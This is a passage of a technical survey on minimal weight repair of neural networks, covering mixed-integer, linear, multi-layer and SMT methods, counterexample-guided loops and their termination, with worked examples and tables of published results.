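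The limit B can affect how many changes are needed. In the first layer of the small network, with the 0.1 margin, raising a₂ to 1.7625 is enough if B = 2. If B = 1, changing a₁ and a₂ by 1 each produces only a tie, so a third change is needed, such as setting b₂ to −0.0125. A very large B avoids this problem but weakens the relaxation, because vᵢ can be as small as |Δᵢ|/B. With B = 1,000, a change of 1.7625 can count as only about 0.002 of a weight in the relaxation.

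### The optimality gap

During branch and bound, the best repair found so far gives an upper bound on the minimum, and the relaxations of the unexplored branches give a lower bound. The difference is the optimality gap. If the solver stopped with a repair of M = 0.75 and the lower bound of 0.269 from the table, the repair would exceed the minimum by at most 0.481.

Binary search with a verifier also gives a lower bound, but only from queries that finish. An optimiser usually has some bound when it stops, and this holds for any objective. The bound may be too weak to be useful, as the first row of the table shows. A repair from an interrupted run should therefore be reported with its gap, so that readers can judge how close to minimal it is.

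### Repairing robot controllers

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* sets up repair as a mixed-integer quadratic program:

minimise Σₙ ‖N_θ(xₙ) − tₙ‖² + δ

Here tₙ is the original target output for sample xₙ, and δ is at least as large as every weight and bias change in the chosen layer. The constraints encode that layer and the ones after it, and require the outputs to satisfy the specification on every sample where it applies. If a target violates the specification, the solver brings the output as close to the target as the constraints allow. The result is not a minimal repair in this report's sense, because the solver can accept a larger weight change to reduce the error.

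The 2021 experiments cover four tasks. The binary variable counts here follow from the network sizes and sample numbers.

| Task | Hidden layers | Samples | Layer changed | δ | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate points by 45° but keep them inside a quadrilateral | 2 of 3 neurons | 200 | First | 0.391 | 1,200 |
| | | | Second | 0.441 | 600 |
| | | | Output | 0.761 | 0 |
| Keep a robot arm's predicted position within a limit | 3 of 20 neurons | 500 | Third | 0.576 | 10,000 |
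| | | | Output | 0.802 | 0 |
| Correct aircraft collision advice on two groups of counterexamples | 6 of 50 neurons | Not stated | Output | 0.000098 and 0.00114 | 0 |
| Steer a mobile robot around an obstacle | 2 of 10 neurons | 100 trajectories | Output | 2.45 | 0 |

As in the small network, changing an earlier layer required a smaller δ, although δ also depends on the error term. The collision and steering repairs changed only the output layer, so they were ordinary quadratic programs and did not test the integer part of the method. The paper gives no running times.

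In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) applied the method, now named NNRepLayer, to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. A network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons predicts the ankle angle from motion sensors on the leg. They repaired it with 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others, under three kinds of constraint: a limit on the angle, a limit on how fast the angle changes, and a ban on certain combinations of ankle and thigh angles. For the last two, changing the output layer produced no feasible solution, so the repair had to change a hidden layer.

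Each cell of the table gives the running time, the share of violating samples that the method corrected, and the share of previously safe test samples that became faulty, all averaged over 50 runs.

| Constraint | NNRepLayer | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle limit | 233 s, 99%, 0.09% | 25 s, 97%, 0.95% | 127 s, 98%, 0.65% |
| Rate limit | 112 s, 98%, 0.19% | 8 s, 88%, 2.47% | 101 s, 98%, 0.28% |
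| Excluded combinations | 480 s, 93%, 0.11% | 18 s, 72%, 0.27% | 180 s, 76%, 0.12% |

The integer program does clearly better than retraining on the excluded combinations. Retraining comes close on the other two constraints, but it needs corrected target outputs, which Majd and colleagues labelled by hand. They tested the angle and rate limits on the physical device with one able-bodied participant, who walked for ten minutes, and report that the repaired controllers kept to both limits.

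Larger networks took much longer. With 64 neurons per hidden layer, repairing a full layer took 6 hours and reached an objective value of 40.29. Repairing only selected neurons took 30 minutes and reached 42.99, about 7% worse. Majd and colleagues found those neurons by first solving the full problem with an added L1 penalty, and the 30 minutes appear to cover only the repair that followed. In other trials they chose ten neurons at random, and some of those selections allowed no repair.

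The largest test had 256 neurons per hidden layer and 1,000 samples, so changing even the last hidden layer would involve up to 256,000 binary variables. They stopped the solver after 10 hours and used the best repair found, which corrected all the violating samples. They give no optimality gap, so the test shows that the method can find a repair at this size, but not that the repair is close to optimal. Even if the solver finishes, its repair is optimal only within the range of weight changes they assumed when computing the big-M bounds.

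### Inputs outside the sample

The encoding contains only the sampled inputs, so its guarantee covers only those. The 2021 paper describes satisfying constraints over an input domain, but its program imposes them only on samples from that domain. The prosthesis paper states that inputs outside the repair set have no guarantee, and its figures for the held-out samples are measurements rather than guarantees.

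Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, go further by alternating between a verifier, which searches for new violations, and a solver, which repairs the network on them. If the verifier proves that no violations remain, the specification holds on the whole region it checked. The paper does not prove that the loop always ends. Its test of the angle limit measured the share of selected inputs around which the constraint held for every perturbation up to a given size. For perturbations up to 0.5, the share was 100% after one round. For perturbations up to 1, it was 88% after two rounds and 100% after three. This certifies neighbourhoods of the selected inputs as well as the inputs themselves, but does not cover all possible sensor readings.

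### Why products of unknowns are a problem

If the small network's output layer can change as well as its first layer, products of unknowns such as c₂h₂ reappear. No mixed-integer linear program with finitely many binary variables can exactly represent such a product when both factors vary continuously. Fixing the binary variables leaves linear constraints, whose solutions form a region with flat faces. The program therefore describes a finite collection of such regions, but the points (u, v, p) with p = uv form a curved surface.

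After the first layer, Ataei and colleagues' training model multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, so it isn't linear, although they call it a mixed-integer linear program. As written, it needs a solver that can handle non-convex quadratic constraints.

The difficulty disappears if one factor is binary. Let v be 0 or 1, let h lie between 0 and U, and let p stand for their product. The following inequalities are exact:

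0 ≤ p ≤ U·v, h − U(1 − v) ≤ p ≤ h

These constraints force p = 0 when v = 0 and p = h when v = 1. Binary variables like v can represent a weight change with a few possible values. For example, c₂ = v₁ + 2v₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then c₂h₂ = v₁h₂ + 2v₂h₂, and both terms have exact linear encodings.

A mixed-integer program can repair several layers at once if the weight changes come from a fixed grid. The result is a valid repair of the original network, so its size is an upper bound on the minimum over continuous weight changes. The solver's lower bound applies only to repairs on the grid, because a smaller repair may lie between grid points.

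### Networks with few-valued weights

Some networks have discrete weights from the start. In 2019, Toro Icarte, Illanes and colleagues, in *Training Binarized Neural Networks using MIP and CP*, used mixed-integer programs to train networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output −1 or 1. If u is a binary variable and the neuron's output is 2u − 1, the product c = (2u − 1)w satisfies:

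c − w + 2u ≤ 2, c + w − 2u ≤ 0, c − w − 2u ≥ −2, c + w + 2u ≥ 0

For u = 1 these give c = w, and for u = 0 they give c = −w. They would also work for continuous weights between −1 and 1, since the neuron's output is already the binary factor. ReLU outputs are continuous, so in a ReLU network the weights must be discrete instead.

One of their objectives minimises the number of non-zero weights, using an indicator variable for each weight. With a small change, the same model could find a minimal L0 repair across all layers of a network of this kind. If w⁰ is an original weight, w is its repaired value and v is its indicator variable, the constraint −2v ≤ w − w⁰ ≤ 2v forces v to be 1 whenever the weight changes. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this, but their training results suggest how far it might scale.

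The experiments used small subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset, with 10 to 100 training images and up to two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The largest network has 12,960 weights. With 100 images, its mixed-integer program has about 1.3 million variables, before any simplification, to represent the products of weights and neuron values. Each run used one processor thread and had a two-hour limit. When minimising the number of weights, the solver found a feasible network for only 26 of the 200 problems with hidden layers. Across all 300 problems, including those without hidden layers, it proved optimality for 68.

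Constraint programming, which searches by ruling out values of discrete variables, was better at finding a first solution, and found one for 153 of the 200 problems. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. In one version, constraint programming finds a network, and the mixed-integer program then keeps every neuron's output on the training images fixed and searches only over the weights. This removes the big-M constraints and the product variables, but may exclude the best solution. On the largest problems, this version's networks correctly classified up to 5,612 of 10,000 unseen images, against at most 1,563 for gradient descent, the usual training method. The researchers recommend gradient descent when more data is available.

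Later work allows a wider range of weights and more training data. In *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020) allow integer weights and train in batches so that the solver can use more examples. In *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a linear function of binary variables and keep the products as quadratic constraints. Their encoding is exact for ReLU networks of any depth if the weights come from a finite set.

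Li and colleagues, most of whom work for a quantum computing company, solve parts of the problem on a coherent Ising machine, special-purpose optical hardware for minimising quadratic functions of binary variables. They report 94.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with an average of 1.1 bits per weight. This accuracy does not measure how close the solution is to the optimum, and they state that the reformulation does not remove the combinatorial difficulty. Their experiments concern training, so whether the approach would make minimal repair practical on networks of that size is still untested.

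## Can the smallest repair be found when several layers may change?

Allowing a second layer to change can make the minimal repair smaller, but it brings back the products of unknowns that linear programs and ordinary verifiers for ReLU networks can't handle directly. In 2021 Refaeli and Katz avoided these products with a tool called 3M-DNN, which searches for a multi-layer repair by solving many one-layer problems. The repairs it finds are valid but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

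### Products of unknown weights

In the small network, let a₁ and a₂ again be the changes to the weights into h₁, and let c₁ and d₁ be the changes to the weights from h₁ into y₁ and y₂. Where only h₁ is positive, label 1 wins on (3, 4) by the margin of 0.1 when

(2 + c₁ − d₁)(3a₁ + 4a₂ − 5) ≥ 0.1

This constraint is quadratic. In a deeper network without biases, each output is a sum over the active paths from the inputs, and each path contributes an input value times one weight from every layer. If k layers may change, the output can therefore be a polynomial of degree k in the changed weights. A solver can lower the degree to two by giving every hidden value its own variable, but the constraints still contain products of variables.

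If no weight changes by more than δ, the left side is at most (2 + 2δ)(7δ − 5). The smallest sufficient δ solves 7δ² + 2δ − 5.05 = 0, which gives (−2 + √145.4)/14, or about 0.7184, slightly less than the 0.7214 needed when only the first layer changes. If the weights, inputs and margin are rational, a one-layer minimum in L1 or L∞ is always rational because it lies at a corner of a region with flat faces, but a two-layer minimum can be irrational. This irrationality is one reason complexity theorists compare multi-layer repair with solving polynomial systems. In L1, allowing both layers to change leaves the minimum here at 1.7625.

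The products also make the set of repairs non-convex, even within one activation pattern. With ties allowed, one of the earlier repairs of (3, 4) changes the weight from x₂ into h₂ by −0.5. Another changes the weights from h₂ into the outputs by 1 and −1. Their average makes half of each change, which gives h₂ = 1 and outputs of (−0.5, 0.5), so label 2 has the higher output again. When only one layer changes, the average of two repairs with the same activation pattern is always a repair, and linear programming depends on this. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* cites the high-order constraints these products create as a reason for changing one layer at a time, and acknowledges that the result is sub-optimal.

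### Cutting the network in two

3M-DNN cuts the network at a hidden layer, called the separation layer. Once the values there are fixed, unknowns in the first half no longer multiply unknowns in the second. With one cut, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original network on every faulty input and record the values at the separation layer.
2. Propose a shift in those values.
3. Find the smallest one-layer change that makes the first half produce exactly the shifted values.
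4. Find the smallest one-layer change that makes the second half turn the shifted values into the right label.
5. Combine the two costs, by adding them for L1 or taking the larger for L∞. Keep the repair if it is the smallest so far, and return to step 2 until time runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 use the one-layer method of Goldberger and colleagues, with Marabou as the verifier. More cuts allow more layers to change, one in each part.

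Refaeli and Katz illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, three hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. On the input 1, the hidden layers take the values (1, 1), (0.01, 100) and (10, 1), and the outputs are (11, −11). The repair must make y₂ exceed y₁ by at least 0.1. Since y₁ is the sum of the last two hidden values and y₂ is minus that sum, y₁ can never be less than y₂ unless the output layer changes. The best one-layer repair changes the weight from the first neuron of the last hidden layer to y₁ from 1 to −1.21. This changes the outputs to (−11.1, −11), and the weight change has an L1 norm of 2.21.

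For a two-layer repair, they cut at the second hidden layer and propose (0, 100) in place of (0.01, 100). In the first half, changing one weight from 0.01 to 0 is enough. The last hidden layer then becomes (0, 1), and the second half needs one output weight to change from −1 to 1.1. The outputs are (1, 1.1), and the weights change by a total of 0.01 + 2.1 = 2.11.

This is not the smallest two-layer repair. The values in the example determine the relevant weights, so a smaller one can be found by hand. It cuts the network at the third hidden layer and replaces the values (10, 1) there with (10, 0). Changing the weight of 0.01 into that layer's second neuron to 0 produces these values. Changing the weight from the first neuron into y₁ from 1 to −1.01 then gives the outputs (−10.1, −10), for a total change of 0.01 + 2.01 = 2.02. Even with the original cut, raising the first value from 0.01 to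 about 0.046 would allow a repair of about 2.082. Refaeli and Katz say that their repair is minimal only for the cut and values they chose.

### Searching over proposals

The possible shifts form a continuous space with one dimension for each neuron in the separation layer. 3M-DNN restricts them to a grid, on which each value moves by a multiple of a step size ε. The grid is still infinite, and the cost can have several local minima on it. Refaeli and Katz try three ways of choosing the next point:

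- Random search samples grid points uniformly and serves as a baseline.
- Greedy search starts from no shift, computes the cost of every neighbouring point, moves to the cheapest and repeats. A neighbour differs by one step in one neuron.
- Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, also moves between neighbours. It tries out sequences of moves and uses their costs to decide where to look next, balancing promising areas against unexplored ones. This can lead it past a local minimum where greedy search would get stuck.

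With 20 neurons in the separation layer, each point has 40 neighbours. Each neighbour requires two one-layer repairs, so one greedy step takes 80 repairs. If each repair took 12.5 seconds, the step would use up the 1,000 seconds that Refaeli and Katz allowed in their main experiments.

### Valid repairs without a minimum

3M-DNN is sound on the listed inputs if its one-layer solver is sound. The first half produces exactly the values that the second half was repaired to handle, so the reassembled network gives the right label. This holds for every repair 3M-DNN finds, even if the search stopped early.

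The combined repair can be far from minimal even when each one-layer repair is minimal for its own half, up to the solver's tolerance. The best shift may lie between grid points, or the search may never reach it. The choice of cut also rules out some pairs of layers, such as the two changed by the 2.02 repair. Both lie after the original cut, where only one layer may change.

The published algorithm is also restricted when there are several faulty inputs, because it shifts the separation values by the same amount for all of them. In the small network, suppose h₂ must fall by 1 on both (3, 4) and (2, 1). The changes b₁ and b₂ to the weights into h₂ must then satisfy 3b₁ + 4b₂ = −1 and 2b₁ + b₂ = −1, so b₁ = −0.6 and b₂ = 0.2. Lowering h₂ by 1 on (3, 4) alone needs changes of only 1/7. A minimal repair will often shift the two inputs by different amounts, and the algorithm cannot find such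 a repair however fine the grid is.

The search also gives no lower bound. An "unsatisfiable" answer in one half applies only to the proposed values, so it doesn't rule out a smaller repair with other values. 3M-DNN can therefore report the size of the best repair it has found, but not an optimality gap.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

Refaeli and Katz tested 3M-DNN on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 10 outputs. They measured changes with the L∞ norm and set ε to 0.5. To compare search methods, they cut the network at the fourth hidden layer. Each search had a limit of 1,000 seconds, except the three-layer trial, which had 3,600.

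| Experiment | Faulty inputs per query | Queries | Method | Average L∞ change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search methods | 1 | 100 | Random | 0.1520 | 0.6865 |
| | | | Greedy | 0.0133 | 0.9430 |
| | | | Tree search | 0.0139 | 0.9430 |
| | 2 | 100 | Random | 0.1970 | 0.6302 |
| | | | Greedy | 0.0463 | 0.9245 |
| | | | Tree search | 0.0478 | 0.9261 |
| Two layers or one | 1 | 2,000 | Two layers, greedy | 0.0305 | 0.9397 |
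| | | | One layer | 0.0307 | 0.9394 |
| | 2 | 2,000 | Two layers, greedy | 0.0459 | 0.9178 |
| | | | One layer | 0.0464 | 0.9163 |
| Three layers | 1 | 1 | Greedy | 0.2510 | 0.8860 |

Greedy search and tree search perform about equally well, and both do far better than random search. Allowing a second layer to change helps very little. With one faulty input, the average change falls by less than 1% and accuracy rises by the equivalent of three images in 10,000. With two faulty inputs, the average change falls by about 1% and accuracy rises by the equivalent of 15 images in 10,000. The one-layer method usually finishes within a minute, while the two-layer search takes longer.

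This small average advantage is almost built into the design. The greedy search starts from no shift, where the first half needs no change and the second half needs only the one-layer repair. If both methods finish that calculation, the two-layer search can't return a larger change. Refaeli and Katz call the two-layer performance "superior", which is more than these averages support. The minimum and maximum accuracies for the two-layer method with one input also appear to be swapped, since the table gives 0.9565 as the minimum and 0.5856 as the maximum.

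To save time, the experiment let the one-layer method change only the network's final layer and the two-layer method change only the final layer of each half. It therefore does not compare the best two-layer repair with the best one-layer repair. The choice of layer may matter more than the number of layers. The average change was only 0.0133 in the search comparison with one faulty input, which did not have this limit but used different queries.

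The search may also have missed larger gains because its grid was coarse. The smallest step moves one neuron at the separation layer by 0.5. That step can keep every incoming weight change within 0.0307, the average one-layer repair, only if the previous layer's values add up to at least 0.5/0.0307, or about 16.3. Where they add up to less, every proposal other than the starting point needs a larger weight change than that average. A finer grid would allow smaller weight changes but require more steps.

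The three-layer trial was a single run on one input, so it shows only that the method can change three layers. The change was 0.251, compared with a maximum of 0.1875 for one-layer changes in the 2,000 one-input queries. Refaeli and Katz attribute the larger change to the larger search space, but without the one-layer result for the same input, it is impossible to tell how much of it was due to a difficult input.

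### Exact methods since 2021

No exact method for minimising weight distance over several layers has been found since 2021, although one may exist. Later work mostly avoids the products or optimises a different objective.

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and every later one. Because a bias is added to a weighted sum, no unknown is multiplied by another. For a single input, APRNN also keeps the original activation pattern, which makes the repair a linear program.

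Suppose each neuron and output in the small network gains a bias that starts at zero. The table gives the minimum L∞ distances for (3, 4) with a margin of 0.1, calculated by hand.

| What may change | Smallest L∞ distance |
|---|---|
| First-layer weights | 0.721 |
| Weights of both layers | 0.718 |
| First-layer weights and biases | 0.631 |
| First-layer weights and all biases | 0.228 |
| All weights and biases | 0.222 |

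Here, changing the later biases gives nearly all the benefit of a full two-layer repair and keeps the problem linear. It also makes a repair possible in the original activation pattern, where changing the first-layer weights alone cannot stop label 2 from winning.

APRNN can change the weights of several layers by solving one linear program after another. Tao and colleagues ran it on ImageNet classifiers as large as ResNet152, which is much larger than 3M-DNN's test network. The result is still not a minimal multi-layer repair. Fixing the activation patterns can exclude smaller repairs, solving the linear programs separately need not give the smallest total change, and the objective includes changes in the outputs as well as the weights.

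Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, use a linear program to minimise the weight change. Every solution it allows is a valid repair, but it excludes some valid repairs, so its minimum is an upper bound on the true one. They too freeze the weights of later layers to avoid non-linearity, changing only the biases there. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* adjusts earlier layers in a separate step and minimises the weight change only in the final layer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies edits that set chosen weights to zero in either layer of a network with one hidden layer, but does not search for the smallest change.

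Two layers can be optimised exactly for a different objective. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a convex program can train two-layer networks to a global optimum when the objective is training loss plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The program treats each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights as one combined unknown. This works because doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged, and minimising weight decay selects the scaling with the smallest penalty. Distance from the original weights depends on the two sets separately, so the same substitution does not work for minimal repair.

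The closest attempt with a solver for polynomial constraints is Cohen and Stricman's *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). They give the SMT solver Z3 formulas that contain products of unknowns, so in theory any set of weights may change. Z3's algorithm for non-linear reasoning can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. Their test networks had 22 and 162 parameters, and each trial had a limit of 600 seconds. Early trials let one weight change, or one weight and one bias, and later ones also tried combinations of weights, neurons and whole layers.

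Cohen and Stricman maximise how closely the repaired network's decisions match the original's, and note that the new weights need not be close to the old ones. For a finite list of inputs, one could instead use Z3 to search for a repair within distance δ of the original weights, and narrow δ by binary search. This would find the smallest repair to within a chosen tolerance, but Cohen and Stricman's running times suggest that it would work only for very small networks.

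Another option is a solver for non-convex quadratic programs, which can replace each product of unknowns with linear bounds that hold over the ranges of both factors, then split the ranges to tighten the bounds. If a repair of the small network with an L∞ distance of 0.75 is known, the first factor in the quadratic constraint for (3, 4) lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and h₁ lies between 0 and 0.25. The linear bounds can be wrong by up to a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, or 0.1875, which is more than the required margin of 0.1. Halving one range reduces this error to about 0.094. Repeated splitting gives lower bounds that approach the true minimum, but a large network has many such products, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

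## How can a repair be guaranteed on a whole region of inputs?

The methods so far use a separate set of constraints for each faulty input, so they cannot cover a whole region directly. One solution is to repair the network on a short list of inputs, verify the whole region, and extend the list only when the verifier finds a counterexample. The other is to encode the whole region in one logical formula and give it to an SMT solver.

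### The counterexample loop

Goldberger and colleagues use the first approach. They start with the original network and a list containing one known counterexample, then repeat these steps:

1. Find the smallest change to the original network that satisfies the specification on every listed input.
2. Run a complete verifier on the changed network over the whole region.
3. If the specification holds, stop and return this network.
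4. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list, discard the change and go back to step 1.

Step 1 is an ordinary pointwise repair, so any exact method for a finite list will do.

Suppose that in the small network, label 1 must win by 0.1 on the whole square where 2.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.1 and 3.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.1, and only the first layer may change. The table gives one possible sequence of rounds, calculated by hand, for a verifier that returns an input where the violation is largest. In every round, a₁ and a₂ equal the L∞ distance, but the solver has some freedom in choosing b₁ and b₂.

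| Round | Input added to the list | Smallest L∞ distance | b₁, b₂ | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5.05/7 ≈ 0.721 | −0.5, −0.5 | Fails at (2.9, 4.1), where both hidden neurons are zero |
| 2 | (2.9, 4.1) | 5.35/7 ≈ 0.764 | 0.36, −0.7 | Fails at (3.1, 3.9), where h₁ = 0.65 and h₂ = 0.686 |
| 3 | (3.1, 3.9) | 5.35/7 ≈ 0.764 | −0.5, −0.5 | Holds on the whole square |

The second input raises the minimum distance. The third leaves it unchanged but rules out the repair that the solver chose in round 2. Three inputs are enough here to find a repair that works on the whole square.

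### Why the result is minimal if the loop stops

Let d be the size of the smallest allowed change that satisfies the specification on the whole region, and let dₖ be the size of the repair in round k. A change that works on the whole region also works on every listed input, so it is one of the candidates in round k. The repair is the smallest candidate, so dₖ ≤ d. If the verifier then proves the specification, the repair works on the whole region, so dₖ ≥ d. Therefore dₖ = d, and the repair is minimal.

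Boetius and colleagues prove this for robust optimisation problems in general, which minimise an objective subject to infinitely many constraints. They also prove that if step 1 finds only a local minimum, meaning that no nearby candidate is better, the final repair is a local minimum for the region.

The argument depends on three conditions:

- **Exact optima.** If step 1 returns a repair that is larger than necessary, the inequality dₖ ≤ d may fail.
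- **Proof of the specification.** A falsifier that finds no counterexample does not establish that dₖ ≥ d, so the last check needs a complete verifier.
- **A fresh start in each round.** Step 1 must measure distance from the original weights, not from the previous repair.

An example with the output layer shows why the last condition matters. Let c₂ and d₂ again be the changes to the weights from h₂ into y₁ and y₂. Suppose the first listed input requires c₂ − d₂ ≥ 2.05, and the solver returns c₂ = 2.05 and d₂ = 0, which is one of the smallest L1 repairs. If a second input requires d₂ ≤ −0.5, the smallest adjustment to that repair lowers d₂ to −0.5, which brings the total change to 2.55. Solving for both constraints from the original weights can instead give c₂ = 1.55 and d₂ = −0.5, for a total of 2.05.

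Binary search finds each minimum only to within a tolerance ε, so the final repair can be at most ε larger than the true minimum for the region. The errors do not add up over the rounds because each round measures distance from the original weights.

Even if the loop is interrupted, every dₖ computed so far is a lower bound on the size of a region repair, and so is any distance that the verifier rejected during the binary search. In the small network, round 2 already proves that no first-layer change with an L∞ distance below 0.764 can work on the whole square. But the current repair is not guaranteed to work on the region until the last verification succeeds.

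As with pointwise repair, the result is minimal only among the changes that step 1 allows.

### A run on an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on one of the 45 networks in a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. One safety property requires it to advise a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions, and an earlier verification had found an input for which the network violates this property.

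They allowed only the output layer's 250 weights to change and minimised the L1 distance. The first and second repairs each changed one weight, and the third changed two. Each change was about 0.002 to 0.003. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair.

The experiment therefore produced a network that is correct on the listed inputs but has no guarantee for the whole region. Goldberger and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been hard to remove because the counterexamples were far apart. Up to the solver's tolerance, the third repair's L1 distance is a lower bound for any output-layer change that satisfies the property.

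### Does the loop always stop?

Boetius and colleagues studied this question in 2023 and found that the answer depends on the model, the region and the verifier.

| Model and region | Verifier returns | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine or deep linear network, on a bounded polytope | A worst counterexample | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron, on a box | A worst counterexample, at a corner if possible | Yes |
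| Neural network, on a bounded region | A worst counterexample | Open in 2023 |
| Neural network, on an unbounded region | A worst counterexample | No |
| Any of these models | Any counterexample | No |

The first two results hold for linear specifications and rely on a box or polytope having finitely many corners. When the requirement is linear in the input, the worst violation is always at a corner, so after enough rounds the verifier must return a corner that is already on the list. The current repair satisfies the specification at that corner. Since that corner is the worst input, the repair satisfies the specification on the whole region.

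This also means a linear model doesn't need the loop, because a solver can include every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for linear regression models used in database indexes, where each prediction had to fall within a fixed distance of the correct position. With a limit of 100 positions, their quadratic program produced correct models in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two repair tools that use the loop. Checking the corners is not enough for a ReLU network, because the worst input can lie inside the region and move when the weights change.

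Their example of a loop that never stops has one parameter θ and one input x, which can be any real number. The two outputs are ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), and their sum must be at least 1. The objective to minimise is the first output. The best solution is θ = −1, which makes the first output 1 for every x. But the objective is zero whenever θ ≥ 0, so the loop can start at θ = 0. If the verifier returns x = 5, setting θ = 6 removes that counterexample and keeps the objective at zero. Every x ≥ 6 is then a counterexample, so θ must grow again, and it moves further from the solution in every round.

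This example does not minimise weight distance. If the objective were |θ|, the distance from a starting value of 0, it would penalise large values of θ, and the loop would reach −1 after at most two repairs. The example therefore doesn't show that the loop can run forever when the objective is weight distance.

The example for a verifier that returns any counterexample minimises a distance, |θ|, subject to θ ≥ x for every x between 0 and 1, so the solution is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample gives x = 1 immediately. One that stops at the first counterexample could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2 but never reaching it. Each repair moves θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ would never reach 1.

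### Guaranteeing that the loop stops

To prevent this behaviour on a bounded region, step 1 can require a margin m on the listed inputs while the verifier checks for a slightly smaller margin m′. The loop must then stop, provided that some allowed change achieves the margin m on the whole region.

Suppose the verifier rejects a repair because its margin on some input is below m′. Every later repair must have a margin of at least m on that input, which is more than m − m′ higher. Within a bounded set of weights and inputs, a tiny weight change can't raise the margin that much, so each repair is at least some fixed distance from every earlier one. The repairs also stay within a bounded distance of the original weights, since none is larger than the smallest region repair with margin m. There can therefore be only finitely many repairs.

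The final repair has margin m′ on the whole region and is no larger than the smallest repair with margin m. The argument works for any counterexample, not just the worst one. In the last example, suppose each repair must satisfy θ ≥ x + 0.1 on the listed inputs, but verification checks only θ ≥ x. Then θ grows by more than 0.1 each time, so the loop stops after at most ten repairs. For a network, the limit on the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of weights that may change.

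Boetius and colleagues leave a similar gap in their network experiments by requiring a repair to satisfy the specification on the listed inputs by a margin of at least 0.0001. Those experiments do not minimise weight distance, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

### Which counterexamples make repair faster?

In the same experiments, Boetius and colleagues compared two modes of one verifier. The "early-exit" mode returns the first counterexample it finds, while the "optimal" mode keeps searching until it finds the worst one. They removed counterexamples by training the network with penalties for violations, so the repairs are not minimal in weight distance.

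The test cases included 34 ACAS Xu networks that violated a different safety property from the one in the 2020 run. Another 50 cases involved a small digit classifier, whose labels had to stay correct under small changes to groups of 25 images. Each repair had a three-hour limit.

On both kinds of network, the optimal mode often needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit mode was usually faster overall because each search took less time. Every repair succeeded with the early-exit mode, while the optimal mode repaired about 82% of the ACAS Xu cases and 96% of the digit cases and ran out of time on the rest. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop in any of their experiments, even with the early-exit mode. This is a practical advance on the unfinished 2020 run, though they used a different property and a different verifier and did not try to minimise the change in weights.

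A falsifier can speed up the loop by finding counterexamples until it fails to find more. The verifier then takes over. On the digit classifier, a falsifier that follows the network's gradients gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples. A second falsifier found counterexamples on these networks about ten times faster than the verifier, but the repair as a whole sped up much less, partly because the final verification sometimes took longer.

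### One formula for all inputs

Cohen and Stricman avoid the loop by giving an SMT solver a formula that covers the whole region. For the small network, with only the weight from h₂ to y₁ free to change by t, it is:

∃t ∀x₁ ∀x₂: if 2.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.1 and 3.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.1, then y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1

Quantifier elimination can solve this by finding an equivalent formula without x₁ and x₂. Here it gives t ≥ 35/17, which matches the earlier minimum of about 2.059. In theory, the same procedure could find an exact minimum for a region even when the repair may change several layers.

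The standard algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, is doubly exponential, and Z3 uses it for non-linear reasoning. It divides the space of all the variables into cells on which every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign. Cohen and Stricman describe the repair problem as Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. They first tried two existing methods for eliminating the quantifiers, but neither could handle even their small networks, so they gave the quantified formula directly to Z3 and let only a few weights change.

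### Choosing which weights to free

Even a small network offers many combinations of weights to free. Cohen and Stricman's larger test network has 162 parameters (weights and biases), which gives 13,041 pairs and 695,520 triples. They therefore suggest a greedy search in which the solver first tries each parameter alone, then tries only combinations of those that worked. To repair two regions at once on the larger network, they used a stricter version, taking the five best single-parameter repairs for each region and trying all 45 pairs of those ten parameters.

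The greedy rule can miss many repairs. Nine of the smaller network's 22 parameters could each repair the first region alone, and these nine form only 36 pairs. Cohen and Stricman tried all 231 pairs and found that 156 worked, so the greedy rule would have missed at least 120. At least three of the working pairs include none of these nine parameters, since only 153 pairs include any of them.

If the search tried every combination from smallest to largest and the solver always finished, the first success would be a minimal L0 repair for the region. Cohen and Stricman instead look for the repair that best preserves the network's decisions, and they often prefer to change two parameters even when changing one is enough.

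### Keeping the old decisions

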